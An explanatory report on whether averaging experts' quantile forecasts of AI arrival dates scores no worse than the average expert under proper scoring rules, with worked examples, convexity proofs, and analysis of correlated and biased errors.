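# Does averaging experts' AI-timeline quantiles score no worse than the average expert?

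## How are experts' timeline forecasts averaged and scored?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do most human jobs. Researchers have polled experts on such questions since the early 1970s, and the experts disagree by decades. One simple way to combine their answers is to average the years they name. Statisticians measure how good a forecast is with scoring rules, which are formulas that turn a forecast and an outcome into a number. A short mathematical argument shows that, under some scoring rules, the averaged forecast scores no worse than the experts do on average, whatever the outcome and however alike their mistakes are, but this isn't guaranteed under other rules.

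### A timeline as a curve and as a few years

Few experts would commit to a single arrival year, so it is useful to have them give a year for each of several probabilities. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used this format, as have surveys before and after theirs. In 2012 and 2013 they approached 549 people in four groups, from philosophers of AI to the field's most cited authors, and 170 answered. They asked "By what year would you see a (10% / 50% / 90%) probability" of machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. For each probability, respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never". The median answers were 2022 for 10%, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

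Three answers of this kind are three points on a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. Statisticians call this curve the cumulative distribution function, or CDF. For example, an invented expert, A, might say in 2026 that some capability has a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2031 and 90% by 2040. On a graph with years along the bottom and probability up the side, these answers are three dots rising to the right, and A's CDF passes through them. A CDF can never fall, because an event that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2031. It is steepest where the expert thinks arrival is most likely. A's curve climbs from 10% to 50% in three years, then takes another nine to reach 90%.

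A quantile is the year at which the same curve reaches a stated probability. A's 10% quantile is 2028, meaning A gives the event a 10% chance of happening by then, and A's 50% quantile, also called the median, is 2031. A's central 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. A gives the event an 80% chance of falling inside this interval and a 10% chance of falling on each side.

An expert's timeline quantiles depend partly on whether the question asks for years or for probabilities, though in principle both describe the same curve. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half of the respondents gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other half gave the chance of such machines within 10, 20 and 40 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*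 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the 50% point was 17 years away for those who gave years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities.

Some experts cannot give a year for a high quantile. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the capability never arrives has a CDF that levels off at 80%, so no year corresponds to 90%. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 28 people chose "never" for the 90% question. Surveys can avoid this problem by asking for quantiles on the assumption that the event happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that did this. Panellists said when they expected most of the panel to agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming that this happens before 2100. The experts' median answers were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for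 50% and 2065 for 75%. Their median probability that it happens before 2100 was 80%, so a forecaster who held exactly these views would give it only a 40% chance by 2050. Conditional and unconditional quantiles describe different curves and should not be averaged together.

### Averaging the years

Two more invented experts, B and C, answer the same question in 2026. B expects the capability somewhat later than A does. C expects it later still and is much less sure.

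| | 10% quantile | 50% quantile | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2028 | 2031 | 2040 |
| Expert B | 2030 | 2038 | 2058 |
| Expert C | 2035 | 2051 | 2100 |
| Average | 2031 | 2040 | 2066 |

The bottom row is the pooled forecast under quantile averaging: the ordinary mean of each column, taken separately. In symbols, if Qᵢ(p) is the year that expert i names for probability p, and there are n experts, the pooled quantile is

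Q̄(p) = (Q₁(p) + Q₂(p) + … + Qₙ(p)) / n

Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, use a version of this formula to combine wind-gust forecasts from neural networks. They trace the method, also called Vincentization, to Vincent (1912), Ratcliff (1979) and Genest (1992). Müller and Bostrom reported averages of the same kind (2036, 2081 and 2183) alongside their medians, after excluding respondents who answered "never".

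Averaging calendar years gives the same result as averaging waiting times. Counted from 2026, A's answers are 2, 5 and 14 years, B's are 4, 12 and 32, and C's are 9, 25 and 74. The means are 5, 14 and 40 years, which correspond to 2031, 2040 and 2066. The pooled years also stay in the right order, since each expert's 10% year comes before their 50% year.

Averaging the experts' quantiles also averages the widths of their intervals. The three 80% intervals span 12, 28 and 65 years, so the pooled one spans their mean, 35 years. Its width reflects how unsure each expert is, and disagreement between experts doesn't widen it. Schulz and Lerch note that if all the forecasts have the same shape, such as a bell curve, the pooled forecast keeps that shape, and its centre and spread are the averages of the individual forecasts' centres and spreads.

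The best-known alternative to quantile averaging is the linear pool, which averages the experts' probabilities at each year instead of their years at each probability. In *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, Taylor and Meng (2023) describe quantile averaging as averaging the experts' cumulative probability curves horizontally and the linear pool as averaging them vertically.

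### The penalty for one quantile

Suppose the capability arrives in 2033. Was A's 10% quantile of 2028 a good forecast? One outcome cannot show whether A is well calibrated, in the sense that events to which A gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. That takes many forecasts. One outcome is enough, though, to compute a penalty, and the standard penalty for a single quantile is the pinball loss. Write p for the probability level, q for the year the expert named and y for the year in which the event happens. The loss is

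p × (y − q) if the event comes after the named year, so that the forecast was too early;

(1 − p) × (q − y) if the event comes before it, so that the forecast was too late.

The loss is proportional to the size of the miss, but the rate depends on the direction. At the 10% level, the loss is 0.1 for each year a forecast is too early and 0.9 for each year it is too late. A named 2028 and the event came in 2033, so A's loss is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. C named 2035 and missed by only two years, but was too late, so C's loss is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The rates differ because someone who names a 10% quantile thinks the event has a 90% chance of coming after that year, so a later arrival is the normal case and should add little to the loss.

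These particular rates also make honesty the best policy. Imagine an expert who shifts the named year q slightly later. If the event has come by then, the shift adds to the loss at the rate 1 − p. If it is still to come, the shift reduces the loss at the rate p. Let F(q) be the probability that the expert privately gives to arrival by year q. The expected loss then changes, per year of shifting, by

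(1 − p) × F(q) − p × (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − p

Moving q later lowers the expected loss while F(q) is below p and raises it once F(q) is above p. The expected loss is therefore lowest where F(q) equals p, which is the expert's true p-quantile. For example, A believes there is a 50% chance of arrival by 2031. If A named 2031 as the 10% quantile, the slope of the expected loss there would be 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so A could lower the expected loss by moving back towards 2028.

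A scoring rule with this feature is called proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general definition: under a proper rule no report has a better expected score, judged by the forecaster's own beliefs, than those beliefs themselves. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Their theorem on quantiles covers more than the pinball loss. One may replace the years by any non-decreasing function of them, such as a logarithm of the waiting time, and the honest quantile still minimises the expected penalty. (Their printed formula for the plain case has an inequality the wrong way round; the theorem just above it gives the right one.)

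Improper rules can look sensible. One example is the "linear score", which is the height of the forecast's probability curve at the value that occurs. Gneiting and Raftery tried it and several other scores on 16,015 records of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each with a forecast made 48 hours ahead. Every forecast was a bell curve centred on the mean of five runs of a weather model, and they looked for the factor by which to multiply the runs' spread for the best average score. The runs lay too close together, with typical errors 1.55 times their spread. The best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41 under four proper scores, but 0.05 under the linear score. A forecaster trying to maximise the linear score would therefore feign near-certainty, even though the records supported forecasts wider than the runs' spread.

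Survey respondents do not face such incentives. AI Impacts offered people $50 for taking part, regardless of how accurate their forecasts were. For timelines, propriety matters mainly because a good score is weak evidence of a good forecast if the scoring rule gives its best expected score to something other than an honest, well-informed forecast.

The same concern applies to single "best guess" years. At the 50% level the two rates are equal and the pinball loss is half the distance between forecast and outcome, which suits a reported median but not a reported mean. *Scoring rules in scoringutils* (Bosse, 2025), a guide to a software package for scoring forecasts, shows this with 1,000 random numbers from a lopsided distribution. A forecast equal to their mean had an average absolute error of 34.5, while forecasts roughly 10 units lower did better, at 32.5. Under squared error, the mean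 did better. Timelines are lopsided too, with a long tail of late years, and a best guess, unlike a stated quantile, doesn't show whether the expert meant the median, the mean or something else.

### From one quantile to an interval

An interval forecast is a pair of quantiles, and it invites two bad ways of scoring. If one counts only whether the outcome fell inside, the winner is whoever names the widest interval. If one counts only narrowness, the winner is whoever names a single day. The interval score combines the two considerations. For a central interval that runs from l to u and leaves out a total probability α, half at each end, the score for an outcome y is

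(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y)₊ + (2/α)(y − u)₊

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term is the width. The other two are penalties for an outcome before the interval and after it, and at most one of them is above zero. An 80% interval has α = 0.2, so each year of a miss costs as much as ten years of width. For a 95% interval the rate is 40, and for a 50% interval it is 4: the more confidence an expert claims, the more a miss costs.

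In this report the score is a penalty, so lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery write it with the opposite sign, as an always-negative reward that forecasters try to raise.

The factor 2/α follows from the same reasoning as the slopes of the pinball loss. Extending the upper end u of an 80% interval by one year always adds one year of width to the score, but it removes ten years of penalty if the event comes after the new upper end. The extension lowers the expected score as long as the expert gives more than a 10% chance to arrival after u, so experts minimize their expected score by reporting their 90% quantile as the upper end.

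In fact the interval score is nothing but two pinball losses added together and rescaled. The lower end l is a forecast of the quantile at level α/2, and its pinball loss, written in one line, is

(α/2)(y − l) + (l − y)₊

When y comes after l the second term vanishes and leaves the cheap rate α/2. When y comes before l the two terms combine to (1 − α/2)(l − y), the expensive rate. In the same way the loss for the upper end, at level 1 − α/2, is

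(α/2)(u − y) + (y − u)₊

Adding the two lines cancels the outcome y in the leading terms and leaves (α/2)(u − l) + (l − y)₊ + (y − u)₊. Multiplying this by 2/α gives the interval score. Each pinball loss is lowest in expectation at the honest quantile, so the interval score is proper as well. Bosse defines the pinball loss with an extra factor of 2, so in that notation one divides the sum of the losses by α instead of multiplying it by 2/α.

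A simulation by Gneiting and Raftery shows that the score can separate forecasts with the same hit rate. They generated 100,000 values of an artificial series in which the uncertainty about the next value depends on the current one, and compared three methods of constructing a 95% interval. All three methods' intervals contained the outcome almost exactly 95% of the time. The first method used the true distribution of the next value given the current one. Its intervals were 4.00 units wide on average, and its average penalty was 9.55. The second ignored the current value, and its average width was 5.45 and its average penalty 16.09. The third minimised average width, reaching 3.79 by shrinking the interval to a single point when uncertainty was highest. Its average penalty was 10.64, higher than the first method's despite the narrower intervals, because its misses were large and came when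 uncertainty was highest.

### From an interval to the whole curve

The 80% interval ignores the median that each expert also gave, and a survey may ask for more quantiles still. The weighted interval score puts all of them into one number. Bosse, who refers to work by Bracher and colleagues on epidemic forecasts in 2021, gives it for a median m and K central intervals as

(½|y − m| + (α₁/2) × IS₁ + … + (αₖ/2) × ISₖ) / (K + ½)

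where each IS is the interval score of one interval and the last subscript, k, stands for K. The weights look arbitrary until one recalls what an interval score is made of. Multiplied by α/2, it turns back into the two pinball losses of its end points, and ½|y − m| is the pinball loss of the median. The top line is therefore the plain sum of the pinball losses at all 2K + 1 quantiles. Division by K + ½ makes the whole thing twice their average.

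With more and more evenly spaced quantiles, this average approaches an average over every probability level between 0 and 1. The limit is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = 2 × ∫₀¹ (pinball loss at level p) dp

Gneiting and Raftery give an equivalent definition of the CRPS. It compares the expert's CDF with that of a perfect forecast, which is 0 before the year of arrival and 1 from then on. The CRPS is the squared vertical gap between the two curves, summed over all years. The squared gap at a given year is the Brier score, the usual penalty for a yes-or-no forecast, for the question of whether AI will have arrived by then. The CRPS is measured in years, and for an expert who is completely certain of one year, it equals the number of years by which that expert was wrong.

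Computing the CRPS requires the entire curve, so an analyst has to fill in what three survey answers leave out. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents to the AI Impacts survey only entered numbers and never saw the curves that analysts later fitted to them. The analysts used gamma distributions, which have two adjustable parameters and so in general cannot pass through three points. One respondent put the 90% point at 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98% there. A CRPS based on such a fit would partly reflect the analyst's choice of curve. The interval score and the weighted interval score need only the years that the experts wrote down.

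### Scoring the three experts

For an arrival in 2033, the pinball losses and scores of A, B and C are these:

| | Loss at 10% | Loss at 50% | Loss at 90% | Interval score (80%) | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Expert B | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 28 | 3.5 |
| Expert C | 1.8 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 85 | 11.7 |
| Mean | 0.9 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 41.7 | 5.6 |

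A's interval, 2028 to 2040, and B's, 2030 to 2058, both contain 2033, so each of these experts' scores is just the width of the interval. C's interval begins in 2035, so C scores 65 for width plus 20 for missing by two years, at ten points a year. The pinball losses give the same total, since 1.8 + 6.7 = 8.5, and ten times that is 85. Most of C's bad score comes from caution about the late end, which an arrival in 2033 made look excessive. If the arrival had been in 2050, A would have missed by ten years and scored 112, while C would have scored 65, all of it for width.

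The mean of the three interval scores is 41.7. This average expert score is what someone could expect if they picked one of the three experts at random and relied on that forecast alone. The pooled forecast is scored by averaging the years first and then scoring the resulting interval once. That interval runs from 2031 to 2066 and contains 2033, so its score is its width, 35. Expert A scored 12, far better than the pool. The guarantee is only that the pool will score no worse than the average expert score, here 41.7, so it can still score worse than the best expert.

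## Why can the averaged quantiles not score worse than the average expert?

The pooled forecast of experts A, B and C scored better than the average expert for an arrival in 2033. For some other arrival years it would have tied, but for none would it have scored worse. This follows from the shape of the pinball loss, and a few lines of algebra prove it for one quantile. The result also holds for the interval score, the weighted interval score and the CRPS, because all of these add up pinball losses.

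### Convexity and Jensen's inequality

The pinball loss forms a V when plotted against the year an expert names. It is zero at the year of arrival and rises by p for each year the named year is too early and by 1 − p for each year it is too late.

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The V is convex because a line between two points on the same arm runs along that arm, and a line from one arm to the other passes above the corner. A penalty that levelled off for large misses would not be convex, because a line from the bottom of its graph to a point partway along the plateau would run below the graph.

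The midpoint of such a line is as high as the average of the two losses, and the graph at or below it shows the loss of the average year. For example, at the 10% level, if the arrival is in 2033, A's year of 2028 has a loss of 0.5 and C's year of 2035 has a loss of 1.8. Those losses average 1.15, but the year halfway between the two, 2031.5, has a loss of only 0.15. A and B were both too early. Their losses of 0.5 and 0.3 average 0.4, which is also the loss for 2029, the year halfway between theirs.

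Jensen's inequality extends this from two points to any number: the value of a convex function at an average is never more than the average of its values. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) applies it to the pinball loss in one sentence. It follows that the average of the years experts name at one probability level scores no worse than those years do on average. A direct proof is slightly longer, but it also shows how large the gain is.

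### The proof for one quantile

If an expert names year q at level p and the event comes in year y, the pinball loss is

p × (y − q) + (q − y)₊

where (x)₊ again means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The part p × (y − q) changes at a constant rate as q moves, so its mean over the experts equals its value at their mean year. Any difference between the pool and the average expert must therefore come from (q − y)₊, the number of years by which a forecast was too late. Call this the overshoot.

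Each expert's overshoot is at least q − y and at least 0. The experts' mean overshoot is therefore at least Q̄(p) − y, where Q̄(p) is the pooled year, and at least 0. The pool's overshoot is the larger of these two numbers, so it cannot exceed the experts' mean overshoot. The pool's loss therefore cannot exceed the experts' mean loss.

Because the argument works for every y, it also holds for the expected loss, whatever probabilities one gives to the possible arrival years, and for the total loss over any number of questions.

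### From one quantile to the other scores

The interval score is 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends of the interval. At each end, the pooled interval's loss is no greater than the experts' average loss, so its interval score is no greater than their average score. The pooled interval is exactly as wide as the experts' intervals are on average, so the two scores can differ only in the penalties for outcomes that fall outside the intervals.

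The same reasoning applies to the weighted interval score, which adds losses at more levels. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that this score stays proper with any other non-negative weights on the median and the intervals. The guarantee also holds with those weights, because multiplying both sides of an inequality by a non-negative number does not reverse it. The levels do not have to be evenly spaced either. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths in the United States, asked for 23 quantiles with extra ones near the extremes, and the guarantee covers an average of those too.

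For the CRPS, the sum becomes an integral over all levels, and an inequality that holds at every level also holds for the integral. Taylor and Meng prove this case as a theorem. The theorem requires the pooled curve to be the average of the experts' curves at every level. An analyst who averages each of three survey answers across experts and then fits a curve to the three averages will usually get a different curve, to which the theorem does not apply.

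### How large is the gain?

Let O be the experts' mean overshoot at some level, counting zero for anyone who was not too late. Let U be their mean undershoot, the same quantity for years named too early. The pooled year then misses the outcome by O − U, where a positive number means too late. The part of the loss that changes at a constant rate cancels, which leaves

gain = O − (O − U)₊

If O is larger than U, this equals U. Otherwise it equals O. In either case

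gain = min(O, U)

The formula does not contain the probability level p because averaging cancels years of overshoot against years of undershoot. Cancelling one year of each removes a penalty of 1 − p for the overshoot and p for the undershoot, which add up to 1 at every level.

The gain is zero exactly when O or U is zero, which means that no expert was too late or no expert was too early. If some experts were too early and others too late, they bracket the outcome and the gain is positive. For an 80% interval, one adds the gains at the two ends and multiplies by ten. The 80% intervals of A, B and C ran from 2028 to 2040, from 2030 to 2058 and from 2035 to 2100, and the pooled one from 2031 to 2066. Three possible arrival years give these interval scores:

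| Arrival | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average expert score | Pool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 22 | 58 | 145 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 2033 | 12 | 28 | 85 | 41.7 | 35 | 6.7 |
| 2061 | 222 | 58 | 65 | 115 | 35 | 80 |

An arrival in 2027 comes before all three experts' intervals. Their 10% years are too late by 1, 3 and 8 years. None is too early, so no errors cancel in the average, and the pool's 10% year is too late by 4 years, the mean of the three errors.

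For an outcome of 2033, A's and B's 10% years were 5 and 3 years too early, and C's was 2 years too late. The mean undershoot is 8/3 and the mean overshoot is 2/3. The gain from averaging is ten times the smaller mean, or about 6.7. All three 90% years were too late, so they add nothing to the gain.

For 2061, the whole gain comes from the upper ends. A's and B's 90% years are 21 and 3 years too early, and C's is 39 years too late. Averaged over the three experts, the undershoot is 8 years and the overshoot is 13. The gain at the 90% level is the smaller of these, 8, which adds 80 to the gain on the interval score. The pool also scores better than the best expert, B, who scored 58.

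A gain of zero doesn't necessarily mean the forecasts were bad. An arrival in 2037 falls inside all three intervals, and the pool and the average expert both score 35. The gain is still 1.3 under the weighted interval score, because the experts' medians of 2031, 2038 and 2051 lie on both sides of 2037.

The experts' disagreement limits the gain. At any level, the gain is greatest if the event comes in the pooled year. O and U are then equal, and each is half the average distance between the experts' years and their mean. The 90% years lie 26, 8 and 34 years from 2066, or 22.7 on average, so the gain at that level can't exceed 11.3, which is 113 points on the interval score. A lemma in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* gives the same limit for forecasts that follow a bell curve. If their standard deviation is τ, their expected loss exceeds the loss of the curve's centre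 by at most τ/√(2π), or about 0.4τ.

Under squared error, averaging helps whenever the experts disagree. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), a study of economic forecasts, describes the "diversity prediction theorem", by which the squared error of the mean estimate equals the average squared error minus the variance of the estimates. The variance of the three experts' medians is 68.7, so the squared error of their mean would be 68.7 lower than the experts' average squared error, even if all three were decades too late. Under the pinball loss, averaging forecasts that differ this much gains nothing unless the outcome falls between the lowest and highest of them.

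### Bracketing in the forecasting literature

The term comes from Larrick and Soll (2006), who studied how people combine the estimates of two judges. They observed that if the judges ever fall on different sides of the truth, averaging must outperform the average judge under convex losses such as the absolute error. They hypothesized that people often fail to see this and underrate averaging. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, likewise explains that averaging two experts does better than picking one of them at random if they bracket the truth, and equally well if they don't.

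Grushka-Cockayne, Lichtendahl and colleagues (2017), in *Quantile Evaluation, Sensitivity to Bracketing, and Sharing Business Payoffs*, turned this observation into a requirement for scoring rules. They proposed that a group's combined quantile should score better than a randomly selected forecaster's only when the forecasters bracket the outcome, and they called rules with this property "sensitive to bracketing". They then worked out which proper rules have the property when a decision maker uses a generalised average, which may transform the forecasts before averaging them. The formula min(O, U) shows that the pinball loss has the property for the plain mean. Some other rules do not, so the scoring rule has to suit how the analyst averages.

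Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, had earlier compared quantile averaging with the linear pool. One of their tests was whether each method captures the wisdom of the crowd, meaning "accuracy that is no worse than the average member of the crowd". Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, credits them with the inequality for averaged quantiles under the CRPS, but Taylor and Meng write that the 2013 article did not discuss that case. This disagreement is only about who came first, since the inequality follows from the proof for one quantile.

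Krüger also gives a condition under which the pool is strictly better in expectation. Over some range of probability levels, the outcome must have some chance of falling between the experts' lowest and highest quantiles. He considers this a mild assumption that excludes only "very peculiar setups", such as experts with identical curves or experts who are certain to err together in one direction at every level. But even a small chance of bracketing satisfies the condition, and it may bring only a small gain.

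### What the proof does not assume

A common explanation of why crowds do well is that individual errors cancel. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) states that this explanation requires many unbiased, independent estimates. The average is then likely to be very accurate.

The convexity argument requires none of this. It holds even if the experts read the same papers and copied each other's numbers, because the algebra contains no probabilities and so no correlations. Correlated errors can shrink the gain, but they can't make it negative. The experts don't need to be calibrated or know anything about AI, and two of them are enough. If only A and B had answered, their pooled 80% interval would have run from 2029 to 2049. For an arrival in 2045, it would have scored 20, while their individual scores would have averaged 45.

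If the experts' errors were unbiased and independent, the pool would be accurate in absolute terms. Convexity shows only that the pool is no less accurate than the experts are on average. The same study calls this version of the wisdom of crowds "trivially vindicated" because it follows from the choice to take the mean.

The proof assumes that every expert named a year at the quantile level being averaged, that they all answered the same question, and that the weights are non-negative and add up to one. The weights need not be equal, but the guarantee holds only if the experts' scores are averaged with the same weights. Suppose an analyst trusts C most and gives A, B and C weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The pooled interval is then 47 years wide and contains 2033, so it scores 47. This is better than the experts' weighted average score of 59 but worse than their plain average of 41.7.

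### No worse than average can still be poor

The pool can score worse than most of the experts. For an arrival in 2033, both A and B beat it, so picking one of the three experts at random would have given a two-in-three chance of beating the pool and a one-in-three chance of getting C's 85. The average expert score depends on the size of the bad scores as well as their number, so a pool can beat the average and still do worse than most of its experts. This happens often in practice. *Wisdom of crowds* examined forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll on the US economy, and found that the crowd beat most of its members in less than 70% of cases. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) similarly warns that when an AI agent's repeated forecasts are averaged, a single run can outperform the average by chance.

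The worst expert is the only one the pool is sure to match or beat. The pool scores no worse than the experts do on average, and that average can't be worse than the worst expert's score. The pool therefore can't score worse than the worst expert, as *Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) points out for convex losses in general.

The pooled interval can also miss an outcome that most of the experts' intervals contain. An arrival in 2030 falls inside A's interval and on the first year of B's, but the pooled interval begins in 2031 because C's starts so late. The pool still scores better than the average expert, 45 against 51.7, because C's score of 115 raises the average. The guarantee does not show whether the pooled intervals are calibrated, meaning that they contain the outcome 80% of the time.

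A single extreme answer can make the pool nearly useless even though the guarantee still holds. Suppose a fourth expert, D, gives 2200 as the 10% year and 3000 as the 90% year. The pooled interval now runs from 2073 to about 2300. For an arrival in 2033 it scores 629, compared with 35 for the pool of three. D alone scores 2,470, which raises the average expert score to 649, so the pool of four is still better than average. Real surveys can receive such answers. Müller and Bostrom's accepted any year up to 5000, and the mean year for a 90% chance was more than a century later than the median. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub removed clearly unrealistic forecasts before combining the rest, and from July 2020 it used the median of the teams' quantiles for a time instead of the mean.

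## What do correlated errors do to the guarantee?

The guarantee holds however the experts' errors are correlated, because it applies to each outcome separately. But the expected gain from averaging is smaller when experts tend to be too early or too late together, because few of their errors cancel.

### A model of correlated experts

Suppose that n experts each name a median year for AI's arrival, and that an expert's error is the named year minus the actual year. Suppose the errors are jointly normal with mean zero, so no expert is early or late on average. Each error has standard deviation σ, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The errors are independent when ρ = 0 and identical when ρ = 1.

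The pool's error is the mean of the n errors. Its variance is the sum of n variances, each σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each ρσ², divided by n²:

variance of the pool's error = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

At the median, the pinball loss is half the absolute error. A bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s has a mean absolute value of s√(2/π), so an expert's expected loss is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The pool's error follows a bell curve too, and its expected loss has the same form with a smaller standard deviation. Pooling therefore multiplies the expected loss by

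√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

This factor gives the following reductions in expected loss, compared with the average expert:

| Correlation ρ | 2 experts | 10 experts | 300 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 68% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 39% | 45% |
| 0.6 | 11% | 20% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 5% | 5% |

At a correlation of 0.6, adding 290 experts to a panel of ten raises the reduction from 20% to 22%. The factor approaches √ρ as the panel grows, so even an unlimited number of experts would raise the reduction only to 22.5%.

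Some pairs of experts are more correlated than others, but this matters little. If the experts' errors have equal standard deviations, the variance of the pool's error depends on the correlations only through their average. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, prove a more general result for squared error. The expression under the square root is exact for any mixture of variances and correlations if ρ is the average covariance divided by the average variance.

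The gain on the interval score is smaller. Suppose ten calibrated experts give 80% intervals of equal width, and the errors at each end have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ between experts. Each end then lies 1.28σ from the outcome on average. The pooled interval is as wide as each expert's, and width makes up 73% of an expert's expected score, so pooling can reduce the score by at most 27%. It achieves nearly all of that reduction at ρ = 0, but reduces the score by only 16% at ρ = 0.6 and 4% at ρ = 0.9.

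The bell curve probably overstates the gain from averaging. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts on 40 panels, all about quantities whose true values later became known. The percentage errors had such fat tails that their running average never stabilized, and averaging the experts' medians was only minimally better than picking an expert at random. One likely reason is that a forecast of a positive quantity can be too high by any factor but too low by at most 100%, which limits the undershoot and therefore the gain. Timelines are similar. If experts answer in 2026 and the capability arrives in 2033, a forecast can be centuries too late but at most seven years too early, so the gain at any one quantile level can't exceed seven years.

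### How many independent experts is a panel worth?

If the errors were independent, a panel of m experts would have a pooled error with variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance for n correlated experts gives the equivalent number of independent experts:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's (1985) *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, a study of how precise a decision maker's estimate can become after consulting sources with correlated errors. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.6 provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and 300 provide hardly more, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.67 here. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 1.1. Clemen and Winkler called such upper bounds "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, discussed the same result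 and found it surprising how little an additional correlated expert usually contributes.

In forecasts of the US economy, the gains from averaging shrink quickly as more forecasters are added. Diebold and colleagues averaged the forecasts of random groups of different sizes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, using data from 1968 to 2023. They estimated ρ at 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead people were forecasting. For forecasts one quarter ahead, averaging five people's answers cut the mean squared error by 16% for growth and 34% for inflation. Averaging fifteen people's answers cut it by only about 19% and 39%.

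Many published correlations between experts are not directly comparable with these, because they are correlations between judgments, while the equivalent number of experts depends on the correlation between their errors. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual number of advertising pages. The mean correlation between their forecasts was 0.60, but good judgments correlate simply because they track the same truth. In Cooke's example of a volcano, every expert will give a large figure for the volume of an eruption in cubic metres and a small one for the weekly growth of its dome in metres.

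Broomell and Budescu also model where such agreement comes from. Each expert in their model forms an opinion as a weighted average of the available cues, plus some random noise. Opinions become more alike if the cues are correlated, if there are more of them, or if the experts weight them similarly, and less alike if there is more noise. Experts who use different evidence can still have highly correlated opinions. If one relies entirely on one cue and a second on another, their noise-free opinions are exactly as correlated as the two cues. An analyst who wants independent timelines would therefore need experts whose evidence is unrelated, and they are harder to find than experts who cite different evidence.

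### How often do two experts bracket the outcome?

To find how often two experts' errors have opposite signs in the model, write the first error as σU and the second as σ(ρU + √(1 − ρ²)W), where U and W are independent draws from a standard bell curve. On a graph of U against W, the point (U, W) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The first error is zero along one line through the origin and the second error along another, and the two lines cross at an angle of arccos(ρ). The errors have opposite signs in two opposite wedges of this angle, so that

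probability of bracketing = arccos(ρ) / π

The probability that two experts' errors have opposite signs is 50% if the errors are independent, 30% at ρ = 0.6 and 14% at ρ = 0.9. *The Pareto Secretary Problem* (2026) uses the same argument to estimate correlations from how often signs agree.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, measured bracketing by asking 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century. Two students' guesses fell on opposite sides of the true date in 17.6% of cases, which in the model would correspond to a correlation of about 0.85. When the same student guessed a date twice, the two guesses bracketed it only 7.9% of the time. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than fifty years of research, also say that errors on opposite sides are rare in practice because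 forecasters use overlapping information and similar methods.

In a large panel, the experts nearly always include some who err in the opposite direction from the rest, but the gain from pooling can still be modest. When ρ = 0.5, each error is the sum of a shared part and a private part of equal variance. Everyone is too late only if the shared part, with its sign reversed, is smaller than all n private parts. Since these n + 1 numbers are interchangeable, the chance of this is 1/(n + 1), and the chance that everyone is too early is the same. Ten experts therefore all err in the same direction 18% of the time, and 300 experts do so less than 1% of the time. Yet pooling 300 experts reduces the expected loss by only 29%, against 26% for ten. When the shared part is large, few experts err in the opposite direction from the rest, and their errors are too small in total to cancel much of the others'.

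### Correlation is not common bias

So far we have assumed that every expert is right on average. If their errors are correlated but unbiased, a panel is too late on some questions and too early on others, and these errors balance out over many questions. A common bias is an error that all the experts share and that goes in the same direction from one question to the next. It can be large even if the rest of their errors are independent.

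Suppose that ten experts' errors are centred on b years instead of zero, with b measured in standard deviations. Pooling then reduces the expected loss at the median by these amounts:

| Common bias | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.5σ | 42% | 15% | 4% |
| 1σ | 14% | 7% | 2% |
| 2σ | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

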